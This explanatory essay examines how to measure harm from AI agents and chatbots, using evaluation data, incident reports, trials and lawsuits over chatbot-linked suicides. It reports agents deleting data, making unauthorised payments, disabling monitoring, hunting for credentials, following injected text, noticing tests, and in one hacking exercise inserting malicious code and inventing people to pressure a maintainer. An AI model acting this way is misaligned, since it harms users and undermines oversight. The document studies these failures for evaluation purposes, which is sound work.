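Evaluators know how many times they ran a test, so they can calculate a failure rate. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models on tasks where it had planted user changes or data that the agent could easily overwrite. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 at avoiding this, compared with 0.88 for the older GPT-5.5 and 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the new models. An agent that does nothing would avoid every overwrite, so OpenAI also measures how often the model finishes the task correctly without destroying anything, where Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44.

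To test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI built simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. It gave the agents ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but always left a safe way to finish the task. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which told the agents when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using another model to simulate the results of each tool call. A monitor flagged bad behaviour and graded its severity.

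| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote data in tasks designed to cause it | 17% | Not reported |
| Destructive action in simulated workplaces, no confirmation policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action in simulated workplaces, with confirmation policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed staff tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The 17% is 1 minus Sol's avoidance score. Sol's failure rate is 17% or 0%, depending on how hard the test is and whether the agent has instructions to ask first. The table of workplace results omits the number of tasks, so it is unclear whether 0.0% rules out one deletion in 100 tasks or one in 10,000.

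The workplace tests also suggest that deletion is the wrong event to focus on. With the confirmation policy, Astra caused no destructive actions, but it made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests, and Sol did so in 7.4%. A payment to the wrong person can be as hard to reverse as a deletion.

The replayed staff tasks give the closest figure to a real rate because nobody designed them to cause trouble. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about one in 740. OpenAI defines this level as behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The category also includes disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive files, so the number of deletions must be smaller. OpenAI's staff may also use agents differently from its customers. In 9.6% of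 the replays, Astra's reasoning referred to being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from flags on everyday tasks. The objection is reasonable for predicting how the model would act in an unusual, high-stakes situation, but everyday tasks are what a harm rate should measure.

Some tests produce alarming figures that don't reflect everyday use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which 66% of 6,560 runs finished the task but triggered a predefined warning sign of unsafe behaviour. It warns that this is not the rate of incidents in real deployments.

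The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI agents had taken unsafe actions that reached the outside world. AISI ran a difficult hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

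Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. That implies such actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These percentages are misleading as rates because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and agents in later runs found and used them. AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained effort by one agent.

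AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some of the instructions were faulty and made it look impossible to complete the exercise without going beyond its limits. The public doesn't use the models under these conditions, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

AISI later tested Astra in a simulation of a similar exercise, with no real targets. OpenAI reports that Astra acted out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out, a thirtyfold difference.

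### Counting only the runs that met the hazard

Runs in which an agent can't reach a live database provide almost no evidence about whether it would wipe one. In the Replit replication, the models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database. Including an equal number of control runs in the total would have lowered the rate to about 25%, and including ten times as many would have lowered it to about 5%, without any change in the agents' behavior.

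It helps to separate two factors:

harm per task = share of tasks that contain the hazard × harm rate when the hazard is present

Across the 108 replications that Wang and colleagues built, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 25% of runs with the hazard. At that rate, it would cause harm in 0.25% of real tasks if one in 100 contained such a hazard, and in 0.0025% if one in 10,000 did. Nobody has measured how many real tasks contain one, and Wang and colleagues chose situations where an agent had already failed, so the 25% doesn't estimate the rate of harm in ordinary work.

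An agent may never encounter a hazard that is present in its environment. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted hazards in simulated apps and recorded whether each one reached the agent. One hazard was prompt injection, where text in a message or record tries to redirect the agent. On average across 16 models, the planted text reached the agent in 56% of runs. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs that contained it and in 19.5% of the runs where they read it, so counting every run made them look about twice as resistant as they were.

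More capable agents also read more of the text in their environment. Suppose one agent reads the planted text in half its runs and obeys it in 20% of those, while a more capable agent reads it in 90% of its runs and obeys it in 15% of those. The more capable agent fails in 13.5% of all runs, compared with 10% for the other, even though it is less likely to obey the text after reading it.

For harms like the PocketOS deletion, counting only the runs in which the agent met the hazard ignores that agents can create their own exposure. The agent at PocketOS found its token in a file unrelated to its task. An agent that stopped at the login problem and asked for help would never have had the power to delete the volume, and leaving out such runs would give it no credit for stopping. This could matter for Astra, which received fewer serious flags than Sol in OpenAI's replayed tasks but more flags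 for searching for credentials. Evaluators therefore need to report both how often an agent reaches a hazard and what it does there.

### Exposure, severity and the human rate

No company appears to have all the data needed to calculate a rate of unwanted deletions. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the agent and Railway the storage. Anthropic could count calls to its model and Railway could count deleted volumes, but neither would necessarily know which deletions the customer wanted. Waymo, by contrast, knows both how many miles its cars drive and how many crashes they have.

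Companies have some useful exposure data. Anthropic has studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. If Anthropic and its competitors published their total number of sessions and the share in which an agent could change live data, researchers would have a denominator that roughly matched the harm. They would still need customers or storage providers to report deletions consistently.

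There is no common severity scale. OpenAI grades flagged behaviour from 0 to 4, largely by how strongly a user would object. METR grades agents by how far they overstepped and how hard they would be to catch. Neither scale measures what the victim lost. OECD's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists economic and reputational harm but gives no severity grade, and software generated the entry's explanation. The entry also lists real estate among the affected industries, though PocketOS serves car-rental firms.

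A more useful scale would record the hours of disruption, the number of people affected and the amount of data permanently lost. Those outcomes depend on backups as well as on the agent, so evaluators would also need to count destructive actions. Otherwise, a careless agent could score well because the backups were good.

We also lack a human error rate for comparison. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from a British accountancy body, recounts a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro disrupted a cost-analysis system in AWS, the company's cloud service, for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon blamed a permissions error and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. That may be true, but without knowing how often engineers delete live data by mistake, we can't tell whether agents do it more or less often.

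Researchers could use the rebuilt incidents for a small comparison with people, by giving engineers the same bug, shared database and instructions that Wang and colleagues gave the models. If half the engineers also wiped the records, the shared database would be a danger no matter who worked on the system, and replacing the agent with a person wouldn't make the data safer.

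## Choosing what to compare the AI with

Human drivers are the obvious baseline for automated cars, but AI assistants have no single equivalent because the alternative to an assistant varies between users. An assistant's advice about a rash could be more dangerous than a doctor's but less dangerous than a relative's.

### Five baselines

Comparing the AI with a skilled professional, such as a doctor or therapist, shows whether it could replace one. Professional bodies tend to favour this baseline, and a regulator would need it to decide whether a company may sell a chatbot as a therapist. In most fields it is the strictest standard, but seeing a professional is a realistic alternative only for people who can get an appointment.

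Much of the advice people rely on comes from friends, relatives and strangers online. Comparing the AI with an ordinary person shows whether it gives worse advice than the people we already talk to. Developers have reason to like this baseline because it sets a lower standard, but their models don't always meet it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, describes research in which several language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did.

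Comparing users of the AI with similar people using a search engine shows what the AI adds to information that is already public. Security researchers and companies that plan to release a model often want to know this, since repeating a dangerous fact from Wikipedia adds little risk. Using a search engine is also close to what many people would do without the AI. *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* found that search engines were the most common first source for health questions, while 13.9% of respondents went to a language model first. But habits are changing. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. Search engines also now often put an AI-written answer above the results.

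The fourth baseline is the same user with no help at all. It shows whether people are better off with the AI than on their own, which matters to anyone trying to reach people who can't get care. Measuring this properly requires a control group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a well-being chatbot for American college students, distinguishes raising well-being from protecting it against a decline. If students generally feel worse as exams approach but the chatbot's users stay the same, the chatbot has helped them, even though a before-and-after comparison would show no effect.

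Finally, developers often compare a new model with their previous one, because they have data on both. OpenAI's clinicians, for example, found that the October 2025 model gave 39% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in hard conversations about psychosis and similar problems, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. Such comparisons help developers decide whether to release an update, but a new model may be much safer than the old one and still be dangerous.

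### One night, five verdicts

Suppose a man is thinking about suicide at 3 a.m. He has no therapist and no clinic is open, so he talks to an AI assistant for an hour. It replies kindly and gives him a crisis line number, but it also agrees with him that his family wouldn't understand.

The assistant did badly compared with a therapist, who would probably have asked whether he had a plan and questioned what he said about his family. The comparison with a friend could go either way, because a friend might have panicked and changed the subject, or might have driven over and sat with him. A web search would probably have given him the same crisis number, but neither the company nor the agreement. If he would otherwise have been alone with his thoughts, the assistant probably helped, unless an hour of sympathetic agreement made him feel more hopeless. If the previous model would have agreed with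 him more and never mentioned the crisis line, the new one is an improvement.

Suppose 10,000 people are in his position, and 20 of them attempt suicide within a week of talking to the assistant. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

| Alternative to the assistant | Attempts per 10,000 people | Rate ratio for the assistant | Verdict on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 10 | 2.0 | Twice as dangerous |
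| Friend | 18 | 1.1 | Slightly more dangerous |
| Search engine | 20 | 1.0 | No different |
| No help | 30 | 0.67 | A third safer |
| Previous model | 40 | 0.5 | Half as dangerous |

The assistant is the same in every row, and the row that matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release an update needs the last row. The first row doesn't describe the man's real alternative, because he couldn't have seen a therapist that night. But a health service deciding whether to pay for night-time therapists should look at that row, because it could provide them.

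The "no help" row may also make the assistant look better than it should. Americans can call or text the 988 crisis line at any hour, so some people who seem to have no alternative could reach a trained person. The result depends heavily on how many would do so, which is an empirical question.

### Net harm

Net harm is the harm an AI causes minus the harm it prevents. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis needs it, but their own estimate for chatbots and self-harm counts poor replies without subtracting any harm that good replies prevented.

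To estimate net harm, we need to know what each user would have done without the AI. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 people would have reached a therapist, 3,000 would have searched the web and 6,000 would have done nothing. Using the rates in the table, we would expect 1 + 6 + 18 = 25 attempts without the assistant. There were 20 with it, so net harm is −5 attempts. If instead 6,000 would have reached a therapist and only 1,000 would have done nothing, we would expect 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 attempts, and net harm would be +5. The same assistant could therefore reduce attempts in a town with no mental-health services and increase them in a town with good ones.

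This calculation assumes that the three groups are equally at risk to begin with, which is unlikely. People who would have found a therapist may be in more distress than the others, or better at finding help.

Net harm also doesn't show who was hurt. A figure of −5 could mean that the assistant prevented five attempts and caused none, or that it prevented 30 and caused 25. Most people would judge those two assistants very differently.

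### Marginal risk and the open-model debate

Marginal risk is the harm an AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The idea became prominent in early 2024, in a debate about open models, which anyone can download. Developers can't recall these models or easily monitor their use, and some researchers feared that criminals would use them for scams, cyberattacks or biological weapons. But criminals could already use search engines and closed models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly assessed how much risk open models added.

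*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step framework for assessing the risk that an open model adds. Researchers should specify the threat, estimate the risk without open models, and examine existing defences. They should then estimate how much risk the open model adds, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions and uncertainty. For email scams, for example, researchers would need to show that an open model can write a convincing message, and also find out whether writing was what limited scammers and whether spam filters and bank checks would stop the extra scams.

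The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus on judging open models by their marginal risk. OpenAI applied this idea in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), comparing its own open model with ones that people could already download, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

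One problem with this approach is that the existing tools keep getting more powerful. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, and everyone accepts 10% as small. After ten models the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that they were inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available. The 2.6-fold increase would show up only in a comparison with a world without modern AI.

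As of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks also compared themselves with competitors in some form, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). A company that does this might weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly ask a regulator for looser safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

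The companies' reasoning is somewhat persuasive when the danger is a determined criminal, who can switch to the rival's model. It doesn't work for bad health advice or poor replies to suicidal people, because those harms grow with the number of people using the weaker product. If two companies have 10 million users each and one lowers its standards to match the other, its own 10 million users become less safe.

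A fixed limit would avoid the shifting baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. But to apply a limit like that to an assistant, we would need to know its harm rate, and we don't.

### A laboratory trial of marginal risk

The clearest way to measure what an AI adds is to randomly give it to some people and withhold it from others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind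 and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. The other group could use the internet with AI blocked, including AI summaries on search pages.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder.

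The results for single tasks suggest a modest benefit. For example, 68.8% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

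If the comparison group had not had internet access, few of its novices would probably have completed anything, and almost any success in the AI group would have looked alarming. Comparing with internet users is more informative about marginal risk, but the result applies to models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since newer tools make fewer errors and people may become better at using them.

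### Medical advice and persuasion

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared AI use with what people would normally do, which is a useful baseline for estimating net harm. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used any method they liked, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

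Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher than theirs. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, with roughly 43% of answers correct. Part of the problem was that users left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only partial information.

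In one medical trial, people using a chatbot did poorly compared with the doctors who set the correct answers. They were worse than people using their usual methods at naming conditions, and about the same at deciding what to do. They did well compared with random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. The participants weren't ill, so the trial measured wrong decisions rather than injuries, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. The trial still shows why a developer shouldn't use a model's own test score in place of a comparison between people with and without the model.

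*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of people at the same task. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The human effects in the table are measured against a neutral chat about another topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
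|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by under 7 pence.

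Much of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The canvassers might have done better in person, so the result applies to text conversations. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

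A developer wants an AI that gives medical advice to match the professionals, but matching professional persuaders could make an AI more dangerous. Whether a persuasive AI does harm depends partly on what it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much political campaigning is already selective or misleading, so an accurate AI could leave voters better informed. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

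### Whether distressed users mirror the population

When OpenAI published its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users, it wrote that mental-health symptoms are "universally present in human societies", so a growing user base will include some people who have them. This is surely true, but some people take it to mean that ChatGPT only reflects distress that already exists. That is a much stronger claim, and OpenAI gave no general-population figure to test it.

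A rough comparison shows how hard that test would be. Suppose 1.5% of adults make a suicide plan in a given year, about the rate US government surveys find. If each of them were planning suicide for only one week, about 0.03% of adults (1.5% / 52) would be doing so in any given week. If they all did so all year, the share would be 1.5%. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users is five times the first share and a tenth of the second. It would match the rate among adults generally if episodes lasted about five weeks and everyone affected told ChatGPT. If only one in five told ChatGPT, the true share among users would be 0.75%, and episodes would have to last about 26 weeks to match.

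Even a perfect match in prevalence wouldn't show that the assistant is harmless. Users might have been healthier than average before they started, and if so, a match would mean their rate had risen. A match also wouldn't show whether the replies made existing distress better or worse. A higher rate among users wouldn't prove harm either, because people in distress may be more likely to seek out something to talk to at night.

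The argument is weakest for emotional attachment to ChatGPT because such attachment, unlike loneliness, develops only in people who use the chatbot. OpenAI detected it in another 0.15% of weekly users.

Researchers could get a better comparison by asking users and non-users the same questions about the same week, and matching them by age and mental-health history. Following them over time would show whether distress usually came before or after heavy use. OpenAI could do part of this with its own logs by checking whether signs of suicidal planning appear in people's first conversations or only after months of use, but this wouldn't show whether something else in their lives had changed.

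The strongest evidence would come from a randomised trial in which some regular users agree to stop for a few months. The trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the weekly rate of suicidal planning, from 0.15% to 0.30%, and about 290,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise of one-fifth. A trial that measured more common problems, such as low mood or poor sleep, could be much smaller, but it would leave the effect on suicide uncertain.

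## Attributing harm that passes through a person's choices

Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault, so nobody has to settle what caused them. This works because the count only includes crashes where the car was physically present. For example, it doesn't include an illness that a passenger develops a week after the ride.

A user of an AI assistant reads an answer, thinks about it, perhaps for weeks, and then decides what to do. To copy Waymo's method, we would have to count every suicide, bad investment and crime among users, and most of them would have nothing to do with AI. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 243 million Americans used a chatbot each week by December 2025. At the national suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 a year, about 34,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A 1% increase caused by chatbots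 would add about 340 deaths, but the national total often changes by more than 1% from one year to the next.

### Cause in court

In law, a but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. Too many things pass this test. If a man loses his savings by following a chatbot's investment advice, the but-for causes include the bank that transferred the money and the aunt who left it to him.

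Courts therefore also ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the defendant's actions. Someone else's decision between those actions and the harm is an intervening act, and an unforeseeable one breaks the chain of causation. In its *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, for example, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let school districts pursue much of their negligence case against social media companies, but excluded harms that depended on unforeseeable acts by third parties. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an act that breaks the chain, with exceptions for institutions, such as hospitals and jails, that had custody of the person.

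In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct must be more than a trivial cause but need not be the only one, and it generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, the negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

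Applying the but-for test to a conversation means asking whether a safer assistant would have replied differently and whether the person would then have acted differently. Engineers can help answer the first question by running the conversation through another model, as OpenAI does to forecast misbehaviour, and reading its reply. This kind of test cannot show what the person would have done next.

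### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using it for ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

The fullest account of Garcia's case is in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). The judge had to treat her allegations as true to decide whether the suit could continue, so none of them is a finding. Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. She also alleged that a therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents allegedly took his phone away, and he found it five days later. According to the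 allegations, a character he believed he loved asked him in his last messages to come home to it.

The companies argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, that the app was a service and so not covered by product liability, and that they had no duty to prevent a user's suicide. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. Florida law normally imposes such a duty only on those with custody or control of the person, which Garcia conceded the companies never had. But the judge held that the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, that they could control that risk, and that this was enough to support a duty at that stage. So foreseeability counted in Garcia's favour before anyone had examined whether the app caused the death.

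Nobody examined it. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle the case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms weren't available. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported that Character.AI had gone bankrupt (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

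If the case had gone to trial, the companies could have argued that the condition the therapist diagnosed was another cause of the death, and Garcia could have argued that the condition was an effect of the app.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his most destructive thoughts. Their *Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

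OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company's answer said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, going back several years before he used it. These are but-for arguments, since they imply that he might have died without ChatGPT. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, which is an argument about foreseeability and intervening acts.

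The hundred referrals are relevant, but they wouldn't make up for a single reply that changed the outcome. A few terrible replies in a long record don't prove that there was such a reply, though. A jury would have to read the exchanges in order and judge how Adam responded to them.

No jury has done so. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and put them on hold until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By August the new judge had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, an early step (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

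In one week in October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed further suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states may have an easier task if they rely on consumer-protection law, which often lets them challenge a deceptive practice without proving that it caused a particular death. For the same reason, a win on those grounds wouldn't establish how many people ChatGPT had harmed.

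### When the user harms someone else

The causal chain is longer when the user harms someone else. Several families have sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In late November 2026, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the claims.

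Another case raises two separate causal questions about one user's conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case, without deciding the question of cause. A jury could reasonably conclude that one death was foreseeable from the conversations and the other wasn't, or that ChatGPT caused neither.

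### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists avoid asking about any one death. They compare people who had an exposure with similar people who didn't, and calculate the rate ratio between the two groups, which they call the relative risk (RR). From that they get the attributable fraction, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without the exposure:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

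The formula is the number of extra cases divided by all the cases in the exposed group. Suppose that 100 in every million non-users die by suicide in a year, and 120 in every million otherwise identical users do. The relative risk is 1.2, and the 20 extra deaths are about 17% of the 120 deaths among users.

| Relative risk | Deaths per million users | Extra deaths | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
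| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2.0 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3.0 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50%. Some American courts have therefore looked for a relative risk above 2. In 1995, a federal appeals court rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs' experts couldn't show that it more than doubled the risk.

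Applying that threshold to every case gives strange results. At a relative risk of 1.2, the product caused 20 of 120 deaths, so the probability that it caused any particular one is 17%, and every family loses. At 2.1, the probability is 52%, so all 210 families win, and the company pays for 100 deaths that would have happened anyway.

The 17% describes the whole group, but one of the 120 might have used ChatGPT only for recipes, and another might have talked to it about suicide every night for months. Anyone who had read both logs would give the two families different figures.

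Like net harm, the attributable fraction can hide deaths that benefits offset. If an assistant prevents 30 deaths and causes 30 others, the relative risk is 1 and the fraction is zero.

### Early evidence on chatbots and psychiatric harm

The formula requires a causal relative risk. The early clinical research on chatbots doesn't provide one, but it suggests what to look for.

Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients, about 0.07%, whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. This percentage isn't a rate of harm. A case appears only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down, which would make the count too low, but some of the 38 might have got worse anyway. The records also can't show how many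 patients used chatbots without trouble.

Case reports give more detail about fewer people. In 2025 Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. They had her chat logs, in which the chatbot reassured her that she wasn't crazy. But she had also slept very little and was taking prescription stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis.

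Surveys can cover far more people. Perlis and colleagues asked more than 20,000 American adults about AI use and mood in 2025, and those who used generative AI daily had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Putting 1.3 into the formula gives an attributable fraction of 23%, but this doesn't show that AI caused 23% of the depression among daily users. The survey took place at one point in time, so depressed people may have turned to AI more often. Depression is also common enough that the odds ratio overstates the relative risk.

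A cohort study, which follows users and non-users over time, could show which came first, but for suicide it would have to be about ten times as large as a trial that measured suicidal planning. Researchers would need to follow about 170,000 people in each group for a year to have the same 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 14 deaths per 100,000 a year, and about 3 million in each group to detect a rise of one-fifth. Countries with national health registers, such as Denmark, have data on deaths at that scale but not on chatbot use, while AI companies have data on use but rarely on deaths. The obvious next step would be to link the two, if regulators could do so without exposing what people typed.

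### Grading single cases the way drug regulators do

Drug regulators often have only a doctor's report that a patient fell ill after taking a medicine. They grade how likely the medicine is to have caused the illness, using criteria that the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, has helped to standardise. A case is "certain" only if the timing fits, no disease or other drug could explain the illness, the patient got better after stopping the drug and, where it matters, the illness returned when the patient restarted it. If the timing fits but something else could explain the illness, the case is "possible".

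Timing is the easiest criterion to apply to a chatbot, because logs record every message to the second. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's claim that Mathias began discussing philosophy with ChatGPT in January 2026, asked it about ending his life on March 30, and died 23 days later. But timestamps can't establish the direction of causation. A person who is already suicidal may open the app for that reason, just as people take painkillers before a doctor finds the illness causing their pain.

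The effect of stopping use is harder to interpret. Garcia's son lost access to his phone for five days, and he died when he got it back. That could mean that the app was dangerous, that losing access to it was, or that five days was too short for any improvement. Drugs can also cause withdrawal, but a doctor usually knows how long a drug stays in the body and what its withdrawal symptoms are.

Researchers cannot test the effect of restarting chatbot use after a person has died, and it would be unethical to send a patient back to a chatbot that might have made them psychotic. Some patients go back anyway, and one woman treated by Pierre and colleagues relapsed three months after she left hospital. She had continued her intense chatbot use, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication and gone back on stimulants, so any of the three could have been responsible.

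Attribution therefore depends mostly on examining alternative causes. A points system for drug reactions that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, and that is still widely used, illustrates this. Five of its ten questions matter most here.

| Question | Points | Habib, on his family's account | Raine, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event follow the exposure? | Yes 2, no −1 | 2 | 2 |
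| Did it improve after stopping? | Yes 1, no 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it return after restarting? | Yes 2, no −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | Yes −1, no 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | Yes 1, no 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | 2 |

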